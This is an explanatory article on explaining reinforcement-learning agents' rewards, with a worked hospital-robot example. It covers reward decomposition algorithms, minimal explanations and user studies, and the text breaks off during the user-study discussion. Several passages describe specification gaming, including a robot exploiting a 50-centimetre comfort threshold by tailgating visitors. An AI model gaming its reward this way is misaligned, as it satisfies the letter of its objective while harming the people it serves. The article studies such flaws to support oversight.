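# Explaining an agent's reward as a basis for trust and oversight

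## What is an agent's reward, and what would explaining it give an overseer?

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring what it does. The software, called an agent, receives a number, the reward, after each step it takes. Over many trials, it shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Robots and game-playing programs learn this way, as do language models in the later stages of their training. People either write the rule that produces the reward or supply the judgements from which a computer works out the rule. The rule therefore comes closer than anything else in the system to a written statement of what the agent is for. Researchers have asked whether showing this rule to an agent's overseers would help them foresee, check and limit the agent's behaviour.

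### A robot at the mouth of a corridor

A hypothetical hospital robot is carrying medicines to a ward when it reaches a corridor full of visitors. It can cross the corridor or take a longer route past the patients' rooms. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* (2026) reports that, by the maker's count, nearly 100 real delivery robots, called Moxi, have gone to more than 25 American hospital systems.

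The state is the robot's situation at one moment: where it is, where the people are, and how much charge remains. An action is a move it can make, and the policy is its learned rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function gives each step a number. Training increases the sum of these numbers over time, usually a discounted sum. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard form, the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward for the next step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This sum is called the discounted return, and a smaller γ makes later rewards count less.

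Suppose the robot's reward has six types, and that one step lasts a second.

| Reward type | Rule | Corridor (40 steps) | Detour (90 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −20 for hitting a person | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| Delivery | +10 on arrival | +10.00 | +10.00 |
| Comfort | −0.2 for each step within half a metre of someone | −1.20 | −0.10 |
| Time | −0.02 for each step | −0.80 | −1.80 |
| Energy | −0.01 for each step of driving | −0.40 | −0.90 |
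| Noise | −0.02 for each step beside a patient's room | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Total | | 7.20 | 6.58 |

Here γ is 1, so nothing shrinks with delay, and the robot has a 2% chance of hitting someone in the corridor against 0.1% on the detour. Each total is a Q-value: the total future reward expected from taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards. The best policy takes whichever action has the highest Q-value, as Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out, so this robot drives into the crowd. (Drawn as a chart with one bar for each reward type, a column of the table becomes what researchers call reward bars.)

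The agent takes the crowded corridor despite a one-in-fifty chance of hitting somebody. Other rewards can outweigh the −20 penalty, and at these odds the choice changes only once the penalty passes about 53. The discount factor, which does not appear in the six rules, also matters. With γ at 0.99, delivery is worth about 6.8 by the corridor and 4.1 by the detour, so discounting alone favours the corridor by 2.7 points.

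### The intended reward, the training reward and the policy

"The robot's goal" can mean the reward its designers intended, the reward they used in training, or the policy that training produced. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call these the ideal, design and revealed specifications, and illustrate them with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is that the mug reaches its new place on time, with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula in the software, which rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and misplacement. The revealed specification is what the robot then does with the mug, which may differ from both.

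The hospital wants medicines to arrive without the robot hurting, frightening or blocking anyone. No sensor measures fright, so the engineers write "within half a metre" instead. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a procedure for this step. Designers list the objectives, ask why each one matters until they reach something fundamental, find a measurable stand-in for each, and set the weights by asking someone to compare outcomes. Even the paper's own driving example shows how much of an objective can be lost at the third step, where "minimize collisions" becomes peak acceleration or jerk. Shi and Knox note that, in practice, even experienced designers commonly arrive at a reward by trial and error.

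In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), the designers chose the reward weights based on preliminary training runs. They also had to rank the ways a trip can end badly. Driving into a pedestrian carries the largest penalty, followed by hitting a fixed obstacle, running out of time, and a "passive" collision, such as when someone walks into a robot that has stopped. The robot is therefore penalized more for running out of time than for some contacts with people, and a hospital might well want a different order.

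A reward formula can leave out some of what people want. One nurse told Proof News that a Moxi robot had followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner until the robot reached its floor. A reward that penalised only collisions could easily fail to penalise this behaviour.

A policy can also exploit the gap. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at DeepMind, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a delivery robot that tailgated visitors at 51 centimetres until they stood aside would incur no comfort penalty. In the opposite mismatch, the training reward matches the designers' intention, but the policy does something useless in a situation it has never met, such as a corridor blocked by an empty bed. An overseer who read the reward could find the loophole at 51 centimetres,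 but not the failure in the blocked corridor.

### What counts as explaining a reward

The six rules in the table are hand-written. A reward can also be learned by fitting a function to demonstrations of the task, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, or to people's choices between pairs of attempts. This helps when experts can recognise good work but cannot write down what makes it good. However, learned rewards are usually harder to interpret, because most of these methods fit a neural network. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) argues that these black boxes hide which factors drive the preferences they imitate.

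There are two ways to make a reward understandable. One is to use an interpretable reward, which a person can read directly, such as a short weighted sum or the small trees of rules that Bewley and colleagues fit to preferences. The other is to keep an opaque reward and add a post hoc explanation, an account produced after training, for example by measuring which inputs change the output most. A post hoc explanation has to be checked for faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what actually drives the output. An interpretable reward does not need that check, because the reader sees the same function that trained the agent.

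Explanations also differ in scope. The nurse in the corridor may want to know why the robot is crossing now, while the committee that buys the robot needs to understand the whole reward. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) treats knowing both what triggered an action and what overall goal it serves as necessary for finding faults. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, also distinguish explanations by medium. A designer can describe the reward's features and their weights, or show the best and worst routes under that reward and leave the viewer to infer the reward from them.

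### Trust, reliance and the overseer's work

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help with one's goals when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the agent's decisions or letting a robot proceed. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe two ways reliance can go wrong. People misuse automation when they rely on it outside the conditions it was built for, and they disuse it when they reject automation that could have done the job. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance, especially when the machine is too complex to understand fully. A good explanation of the reward would replace some of that trust with knowledge.

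In practice, people's reliance on AI does not always match their trust in it. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI systems as unreliable, especially at mathematics, but used them heavily because nobody else was available at two in the morning. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Less trust is also not always safer, because it may lead people to avoid a system altogether (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 2026).

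An overseer needs calibrated reliance, which means relying on the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose ten of a hospital robot's next hundred trips will go badly unless someone steps in. A nurse who never steps in will be right about ninety trips but will prevent none of the bad ones. A nurse who halts ten trips at random will, on average, stop one bad trip and nine good ones. With calibrated reliance, a nurse would halt only the ten bad trips. Calibrated reliance can also look like distrust. Proof News reports that nurses at one hospital refused to send blood samples with the robot Moxi because it got lost between floors and the samples might spoil on the way. On that evidence, the nurses were probably right.

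*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor it and intervene when necessary. For the delivery robot, this involves five tasks. The overseer has to predict whether the robot will cross the corridor during visiting hours, and check its reward and behavior against what the hospital wants. If the comfort penalty is too weak, someone has to correct it and retrain the robot. Someone may also constrain the robot, for instance by closing the corridor to it during visiting hours. This constraint is separate from the reward, so no amount of saved time can outweigh it. Someone must also be able to stop the robot.

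European law describes much of the same work. The oversight clause of the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and halt it, while staying aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The clause does not mention rewards. It is not yet binding, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027, as the Ukrainian business outlet Ekonomichna Pravda reported in *Something Went Wrong* (2026).

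These tasks allow different amounts of time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which means catching a single bad output, from systemic oversight, which means retraining or redesigning the system. A full account of the reward suits systemic oversight better, because an overseer has no time to weigh six coefficients when a robot is about to hit a visitor.

### Why explain the reward and not the policy?

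A policy is usually a neural network with many thousands of weights or more, while a reward can often be written in a few lines. The crowd-navigation robot in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) was trained with a reward of +10 for reaching the goal, −20 for touching a person, a graded penalty for coming within 25 centimetres of one, 4 points for every metre of progress, and −0.025 for each step. *HEIGHT* (2024) describes a similar robot with +20 for the goal and −20 for a collision. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses +1 for the goal and −0.5 for hitting a person. On paper, one collision cancels two arrivals for the first robot, one for the second and half of one for the third. A hospital manager with no training in machine learning can see that difference and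 argue about it, which is hard to imagine with three neural networks.

A reward may also still apply after the agent's environment changes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper gave inverse reinforcement learning its first algorithms, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If builders wall off the corridor, the old policy may be worthless, but the six rules still rank the remaining routes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the same point about small changes, such as a different level of noise in how the environment responds.

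Bewley and colleagues make a more ambitious argument about learned rewards. They say such a reward has a "triple status": it models the preferences people revealed, sets the norm for the agent's behaviour, and causally links the two. Someone who can read the reward can examine both whether it captures those preferences correctly and what it trained the agent to do. A description of the policy doesn't directly show either.

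*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives an example of why that could matter before an agent goes into service. A self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people crossing with dogs, but no dog ever crosses alone. Four rewards fit the recordings equally well: stop for pedestrians, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs, and stop for any object, even a plastic bag. The designers intended only the third. A car with the second would behave perfectly in every recorded scene but might run over a stray dog. The weights behind the reward, however, are 0.15 for "dogs" and 0.5 for "pedestrian and dogs", and a critic who sees them can question them before the car meets a stray. This is a worked illustration and doesn't measure whether real critics would notice the problem.

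The example also counts against the argument. If four rewards fit the same behaviour, a method that infers a reward from behaviour can return a wrong one that is still easy to read. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the inference ill-posed for this reason, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that the inferred reward may not carry over to new conditions.

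A reward is short partly because it leaves out the environment and the learning process, and the agent's behaviour depends on both. The six rules don't include the length of each route, the odds of a collision or the discount factor, and an overseer needs all three to predict that the robot will cross. Sanneman and Shah caution that people may understand every weight and still be unable to turn the weights into a plan. Watching the policy run at least shows some of the agent's behaviour directly.

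The claim that explaining rewards supports oversight is really a chain of claims:

1. The reward is available in a form that a person can read.
2. The person who reads it understands it, including how its parts trade off.
3. The reward, so understood, predicts what the agent will do.
4. Where the reward is wrong, the fault becomes visible.
5. People who see a fault act well on it, and leave the agent alone when there is none.

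Reading a reward, understanding it, predicting behaviour from it and finding its faults can each fail while the others succeed. The reward models behind language models are usually large networks themselves, so an overseer can't simply read them. Understanding can fail even when the reward is only five lines long. *HEIGHT* presents each coefficient as a sign of that subtask's priority, but the totals over a trip can suggest different priorities. In the similar reward of *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, the 4 points a metre come to about 40 over ten metres, before discounting, compared with 10 for arriving. Prediction fails in the empty bed example because the fault is in the policy rather than the reward. Faults can stay hidden because a list shows only what was included, so a reader of the six rules has no particular reason to think of lifts.

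*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, knowledge of the risk and the remedy, enough self-control to carry out the remedy, and the intention to do so. Explanations can supply the knowledge, but the overseer also needs the other three. For example, a night nurse who knows exactly why a robot is about to enter a crowd of visitors but has no way to stop it can only shout a warning.

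## How does splitting the reward into parts explain a decision?

The hospital robot's Q-values were 7.20 for the corridor and 6.58 for the detour. The robot chooses its route by comparing these totals, but an overseer who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether it chose the corridor because that route was quicker or because it avoided the patients' rooms. The six rows of the table show the reason. Most agents have no such breakdown, because the training software adds the reward types together at every step and the agent learns only from the sum. Reward decomposition keeps the types separate and learns a Q-value for each.

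### Splitting the Q-value

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start with a set C of reward types. After each step, the agent receives a vector, which is a list with one number for each type, instead of a single number. If R_c(s, a) is the reward of type c for taking action a in state s, the ordinary reward is the sum over all the types:

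R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

The agent still learns to maximise this sum. Now let Q_c(s, a) be the Q-value that counts only rewards of type c. The Q-value then splits in the same way as the reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

This follows from the basic rule of probability that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves it for the slightly more general case in which each type has its own weight. The types only have to add up. Each one can be complicated, like the robot's comfort penalty, which switches on abruptly at half a metre.

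The bars therefore add up to the Q-value, the number the agent uses to rank its actions. Most post hoc explanations can't offer this. But the split holds only if all the parts use the same discount factor and describe the same policy. For example, if the people bar described a robot that waits for visitors to pass and the time bar described one that pushes through, the bars would not add up to either robot's Q-value.

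Researchers first split rewards to make learning easier. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator added up their Q-values and chose the action with the highest sum. A subagent with a narrow reward could sometimes ignore much of the state. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to an agent collecting five fruits on a grid. They gave each of the ten possible fruit locations its own reward, so that each part depended on little more than the agent's position and one fruit. Their method, HRA, clearly outperformed a standard agent with the same neural network, and it beat human scores at Ms. Pac-Man.

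Splitting the reward among ten fruit locations makes learning easier, but nobody would give those locations as reasons for a decision. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) used the technique to explain decisions by having programmers annotate their code with reward types that are meaningful to people.

### Three ways to learn the parts

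An agent learns Q-values by repeated correction. It takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c of each type, and arrives in a new state s′. The software then moves each old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target, made up of the reward just received and the discounted value of what comes next:

new Q_c(s, a) = (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the next action assumed in the update. The three algorithms that Juozapaitis and colleagues write in this form differ only in the choice of a′.

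| Algorithm | Next action a′ assumed in the update | Policy that the parts describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for type c alone | A different policy for each type |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent really takes next, random moves included | The exploring policy used in training |
| Decomposed Q-learning | The action with the highest sum over all types | The policy that maximises the sum |

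HRA's choice can stop an agent from doing anything. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example, adapted here to the hospital. A robot stands between wards A and B. A delivery to either ward earns 10 and ends the trip, γ is 0.9, and the robot can also wait for a step.

Under HRA, the parts for wards A and B each give waiting a value of 9, on the assumption that the robot will go to that part's ward on the next step. Waiting is therefore worth 18 in total, while setting off for either ward is worth 10. The values are the same at every step, so the robot keeps waiting and never delivers anything, even though its reward bars would show two deliveries on the way.

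The general fault is that HRA adds up the best outcomes for each type, although the agent can take only one action:

Σ_c max_a Q_c(s′, a) ≥ max_a Σ_c Q_c(s′, a)

The two sides are equal when one action is best for every type. HRA overestimates when the types favour different actions, which is also when an overseer most needs an explanation. Laroche and colleagues saw the effect in a maze game with fruit and ghosts. With γ at 0.9, the HRA-style agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, it played almost perfectly, but it could not detect distant fruit once the rewards had a little noise.

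Van Seijen and colleagues knew that HRA's target generally doesn't lead to the best policy, but accepted this because it made learning easier. That trade-off may be reasonable for getting a high score at Ms. Pac-Man, but it's a poor one for explaining decisions, because the bars then describe several imaginary agents, each pursuing one type of reward, rather than the agent the overseer is watching.

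Decomposed SARSA avoids this problem by using the action that the agent actually takes next. Every part shares that action, so the parts add up. However, during training, agents explore by acting at random in a fraction ε of steps to find out what happens. People usually switch exploration off once the agent is at work, but the parts still include the results of the random moves. If these moves raised the hospital robot's chance of hitting someone in the corridor from 2% to 6%, its people bar would read −1.20 instead of −0.40, showing three times the working robot's risk.

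Training with less exploration doesn't solve this. An explanation compares the chosen action with one the agent would not choose, and the agent has to try such actions to learn what they are worth. In a user study by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a SARSA-trained agent overestimated future harm to its allies for this reason. Only participants who saw reward bars pointed out the overestimate.

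Decomposed Q-learning finds the action with the highest total in the new state, then updates every part using that same action. Suppose this action is to go to A for the robot between two wards. The part for A still gives waiting a value of 9, but the part for B now gives it 0. Waiting is therefore worth 9 in total and setting off at once is worth 10, so the robot sets off.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that this rule works in the tabular case, where the software stores a separate number for every combination of state, action and reward type. Each Q_c converges, with probability 1, to the true value of type c under the optimal policy. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate α must shrink slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite.

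Half of the result was already known. Adding the updates for all the types gives ordinary Q-learning, so the total converges by the standard proof. Laroche and colleagues had used the same rule, which they call "empathic" planning, and shown that the total is optimal if every part has access to the full state.

Proving that the parts become correct is harder, because the standard proof requires each update to be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. Early in training, updates to the parts don't seem to be contractions, because the target for the people part depends on the overall best action, which may still change with the time part. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the updates become contractions after a finite number of steps, and that the parts then converge to their correct values. The explanation depends on this stronger result because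 the bars show the parts, although the agent needs only the correct total to act well.

The theorem's guarantee holds only for values stored in a table. A robot with cameras meets too many situations to store a number for each, so it needs neural networks. The guarantee also requires the agent to try everything infinitely often, which no real robot does. Juozapaitis and colleagues also describe a version that trains a neural network for each type of reward towards the same kind of target, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

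### From bars to reasons

The tallest of the hospital robot's bars is delivery, at 10 points. It explains nothing about the robot's choice of route, because it is 10 for both routes. Only the differences between two actions matter. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define the reward difference explanation, or RDX, which subtracts the bars of one action from those of another:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

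A positive Δ_c is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason for a₂. Subtracting the detour's values from the corridor's gives +1.00 for time, +0.60 for noise, +0.50 for energy, −0.38 for people, −1.10 for comfort and 0 for delivery. These add up to the corridor's lead of 0.62.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares moving left with moving left while firing in the Atari game Gopher. The difference between the two actions was +0.396 for the reward connected with the gopher and −0.047 for the reward connected with the ground, so the gopher reward accounts for the choice.

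Two bars are easy to compare, but some agents have many more types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 that has over ten. For such cases they propose the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which gives the fewest advantages that justify the choice and the fewest drawbacks that make all those advantages necessary.

Suppose the engineers have raised several of the hospital robot's weights and retrained it. The corridor is now so full that the robot sometimes gets stuck and never arrives. The differences, this time for the detour minus the corridor, are as follows.

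| Reward type | Detour minus corridor |
|---|---|
| People | +5 |
| Delivery | +3 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Time | −4 |
| Energy | −2 |
| Noise | −1 |
| Total | +2 |

The robot takes the detour. The minimal explanation takes four steps to work out:

1. Add up the drawbacks of the chosen action to get its disadvantage, d = Σ |Δ_c| over all types with Δ_c < 0. Here d = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d. This set is MSX⁺. People alone gives 5, which is too little, but people and delivery together give 8.
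3. Subtract the smallest member of MSX⁺ from its sum to get the just-insufficient advantage, v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, with both terms taken over MSX⁺. Here v = 8 − 3 = 5.
4. Find the smallest set of drawbacks whose combined size is greater than v. This set is MSX⁻. Time alone gives 4, which is too little, but time and energy together give 6.

In words, the robot takes the detour because it is less likely to hit someone and more likely to arrive, although the detour takes more time and energy. The explanation needs both advantages because the 5 points for people alone would not outweigh the 6 points for time and energy. It leaves out comfort and noise. A computer can quickly find the sets of advantages and drawbacks by adding the largest items first. Where several sets of the same size would work, Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the one with the largest sum.

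The same procedure gives a more troubling result for the robot in the original table, which crosses the crowded corridor. The corridor's drawbacks total 1.48. Its advantages in time and noise total 1.60, which is enough to outweigh them, so v is 1.00. The drawback in comfort alone is 1.10, which exceeds v. The minimal explanation is therefore that the robot crosses the corridor to save time and avoid noise near the patients, even though this reduces the visitors' comfort.

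The minimal explanation leaves out the one-in-fifty chance of hitting somebody. The calculation is correct, because a collision term of 0.38 does play little part in the decision. But an overseer would want to see this term and ask why it is so small. The full list of differences includes it. A minimal explanation ranks reasons by their size under the current reward, so it tends to leave out anything important that the reward weights too lightly. An overseer checking the reward should therefore look at all the bars.

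### CliffWorld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the three algorithms in two small simulated environments and inspected the resulting agents themselves. The studies show what experts could discover about their own systems, but not whether other people would have noticed the same things.

CliffWorld is a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. The reward types are cliff, gold, monster and treasure. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and gains 10 for a gold bar, 1 for the smaller treasure and 15 for the larger one. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy is to go around the cliffs and past the monster to the larger treasure.

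The grid is small enough that the researchers could compute the true value of every part and measure the error in the learned values. The error fell to nearly zero for decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA, and both learned the best policy. HRA's error stayed large, and its agent failed.

They looked at HRA's bars to find out why. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent should have moved up. Instead it kept moving right into the wall until the episode ended. Its bars for treasure were similar to those of the other agents, but HRA also predicted a reward for gold for every action except moving up.

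The agent would not actually have collected this gold. The gold estimate was based on the agent hitting the wall and then collecting the gold among the cliffs, while the treasure estimate was based on it going up afterward and taking the treasure. Moving up immediately ended the episode and ruled out any gold, so hitting the wall had the higher total. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, delaying a treasure of 15 by one step reduces its value by only 0.15 points, so even a small reward that the agent would never receive could have tipped the decision.

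The bar for gold correctly explained why the agent hit the wall, because the value it showed was decisive in that choice. But the agent was never going to collect the gold, so the bar would have misled an overseer who asked what the agent would do next.

The networks used for decomposed Q-learning in CliffWorld had no hidden layers, and their input only indicated which cell the agent was in. Van Seijen and colleagues point out, about a similar version of HRA, that a network of this kind amounts to a table. The near-zero error is therefore in line with the theorem, but we can't infer much from it about how accurate the parts would be for a robot with a large network.

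Lunar Lander is closer to that case, with one hidden layer of 64 units in each network. The agent controls a rocket by firing one of three engines or doing nothing. It gains 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash, and loses points for using fuel. It also receives shaping rewards, extra points that guide learning, for staying upright, approaching the pad, keeping its speed down and touching the ground with its legs. The researchers report no true values for the parts here, so the accuracy of the bars is unknown.

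The decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA agents both learned to land well, but to the researchers' surprise, the shaping rewards almost entirely determined what they did. Even near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the minimal explanation consisted mainly of speed and distance from the pad. The agents' good behaviour therefore depended on the shaping rewards encouraging the right actions, which a designer might want to know before changing those rewards.

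MacGlashan and colleagues found the same pattern with a different learning algorithm. Over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence on the agent's decisions.

HRA's agent crashed. Its bars show that it did nothing rather than fire an engine because firing would incur penalties for fuel, speed and instability, and a crash would end those penalties early. The bars also revealed that some of HRA's forecasts for penalties were large positive numbers, which must be wrong because a penalty can never add points. The researchers traced this error to Adam, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive values early in training, and the updates then amplified them. A single total would have blended the positive and negative parts, making the wrong sign very hard to see.

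Some of these errors also occur in better algorithms. MacGlashan and colleagues found that their agent's forecasts for the crash penalty were close to zero, and sometimes positive, after it had learned to land. Forcing the forecasts to stay negative made them easier to read but didn't change how well the agent flew.

The researchers also compared the forecasts with the rewards that later arrived. Most matched, but the forecast for landing went flat after touchdown. The simulator gave the landing reward only after many more steps, during which nothing the agent could observe changed. The forecast improved when the researchers gave the agent a measure of how long it had been still. This kind of check suits oversight well because it tests the forecasts against what actually happened.

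### What the bars depend on

Reward decomposition is still a standard way to explain an agent's choices in terms of its rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the reward difference and the minimal sufficient explanation, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents decomposed Q-learning to communications engineers. But many agents don't meet the method's requirements.

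Whoever chooses the reward types partly decides what an overseer can notice. Van Seijen and colleagues note that a reward can be split in infinitely many ways, and each split gives different bars for the same behaviour. If the engineers combined collisions and comfort into one type called "people nearby", the minimal explanation of the corridor trip would list it as the critical drawback. The explanation would then include the visitors' safety again, but an overseer could no longer tell a collision from a close pass.

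A language model can do some of this work. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a model read the code of a reward function, identify its components and rewrite the code to report each one separately. They tried this on a simulated system of four connected water tanks. The model picked the right explanation tool for about 97% of test questions, but the researchers judged the explanations only by looking at examples. It therefore remains unclear how reliably such a model would divide up a messier reward.

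The bars are forecasts, and they can be wrong even when the reward is right. MacGlashan and colleagues warn against treating them as ground truth. A hospital could compare them with its logs, for example by checking whether detours reduce comfort by 0.10 points on average. But the logs cover only the routes that the robot takes. If it always takes the detour, the hospital can't use them to check the robot's forecast for the corridor, and the explanation depends just as much on that forecast. Testing it would take a simulator or some deliberate trips through the corridor.

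The forecasts also apply to only one policy, so the bars can't reliably show what the agent would do under other weights. The earlier estimate that a collision penalty above 53 would change the robot's route assumes that the rest of its behaviour stays the same. A robot retrained with a penalty of 60 might learn to cross the corridor slowly, hit fewer people, and still prefer the corridor to the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

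The same limit applies to *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the value of players' actions from 95 Japanese league matches. The method separates the expected totals of tactical features from the weights on those features, so an analyst can try other weights. But the totals come from how the players actually behaved, so new weights show how the value of that behaviour would change, not how a team that played for those weights would behave.

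The method also needs Q-values, which some kinds of training, including much language model training, don't use. Many agents, including most that control motors, don't choose from a short list of actions. MacGlashan and colleagues extend decomposition to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses the action and another estimates its value. A robot that can steer at any angle has infinitely many actions to compare, so they instead measure a reward type's influence by removing it from the total and seeing how far the agent's preferred action would shift.

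Splitting the value doesn't have to make the agent perform worse. Across eight benchmark environments, the simplest version of their method did worse than the ordinary algorithm, but an improved version slightly outperformed it. They add that the bars are less informative for agents that learn directly from the rewards they collect, because the forecasts are less closely linked to those agents' decisions.

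Kim and colleagues run a simulation forward from the agent's current state and add up each type of reward, instead of using learned Q-values. This method works on a trained agent without retraining it, and it shows when each reward is due. It requires a good simulator, which may not exist for a hospital corridor full of visitors.

Even accurate bars don't show what the agent is going to do. Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, argue that this can make an explanation of one step ambiguous, so they add the agent's current subgoal as context. For example, the hospital robot's comfort bar of −1.20 stands for six seconds spent too close to people. The robot could be about to follow one visitor for six seconds or brush past six visitors for a second each, and a nurse might object to only one of these. The bar also doesn't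 show when this will happen, so *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the forecast by time step instead of by type.

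## Do people understand an agent better after seeing its rewards?

The reward bars for CliffWorld and Lunar Lander made sense to the researchers who built those agents. Testing whether they would make sense to someone else, such as a nurse, requires experiments with people, and few have been done. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

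The experiments also measure different things. Participants may have to describe how an agent makes decisions, predict its next action, rank its rewards by importance, or name its goal. Someone who can do one of these can't necessarily do the others. For example, a nurse who has seen the hospital robot take the corridor every morning can predict that it will do so again without knowing why.

### Describing how an agent decides

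Anderson and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They published a longer analysis of the same experiment as *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

The agent played a simple strategy game. It controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each turn it had to attack an object in one of them. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies suffered damage. Every participant went through the same 14 decisions in a session of about two hours. There were four groups of about 30 people:

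- The control group saw the map, the agent's action and the score.
- The bars group also saw reward bars, six for each of the four quadrants.
- The saliency group saw saliency maps instead of bars.
- The combined group saw both.

A saliency map is an image highlighting the parts of the input that most affect the output. To make these maps, the software changed one object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%. The more the Q-value changed, the brighter the object appeared.

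At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer insights and subtracted a few for errors.

The combined group's descriptions scored significantly higher than the control group's (p = .005, the probability of a gap at least this large if the displays made no difference). The variance table in the longer analysis implies a gap of about 23 points out of 100.

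The evidence for bars alone is weaker. People who saw bars scored higher than people who did not (p = .0123), but this comparison includes the combined group, so nearly half of the people who saw bars also had saliency maps. Anderson and colleagues conclude that only both displays together produced a significant improvement over the control group. The same kind of comparison for saliency maps missed the usual .05 threshold (p = .0858).

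The two displays also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars, which is unsurprising because the bars show expected scores. Noticing that the agent overestimates harm to its allies is a better test. Only eight people pointed this out, all of them among the about 62 who saw bars.

The person who wrote the highest-scoring description, a member of the combined group, noticed that the agent had come to place a positive value on its own destruction, which an overseer would want to know. It did so because surviving with low health would have left it with only allies to attack.

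Saliency maps were more useful for noticing that the agent's behaviour changed near the end of its life, when it tended to make suicidal attacks. Ten of the 15 people who described this change had seen the maps.

People with experience of strategy games or engineering wrote better descriptions in the control and saliency groups, but this made little difference in the two groups with bars. Perhaps the bars supplied some of what gamers and engineers already knew, but the researchers found this pattern by looking back through the data, so it needs a separate test.

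### Predicting the next action

Before each decision, participants also guessed what the agent would attack. They saw the explanation only after guessing, so the bars could help only by teaching them something they could use in later guesses. No group's guesses improved over the 14 decisions.

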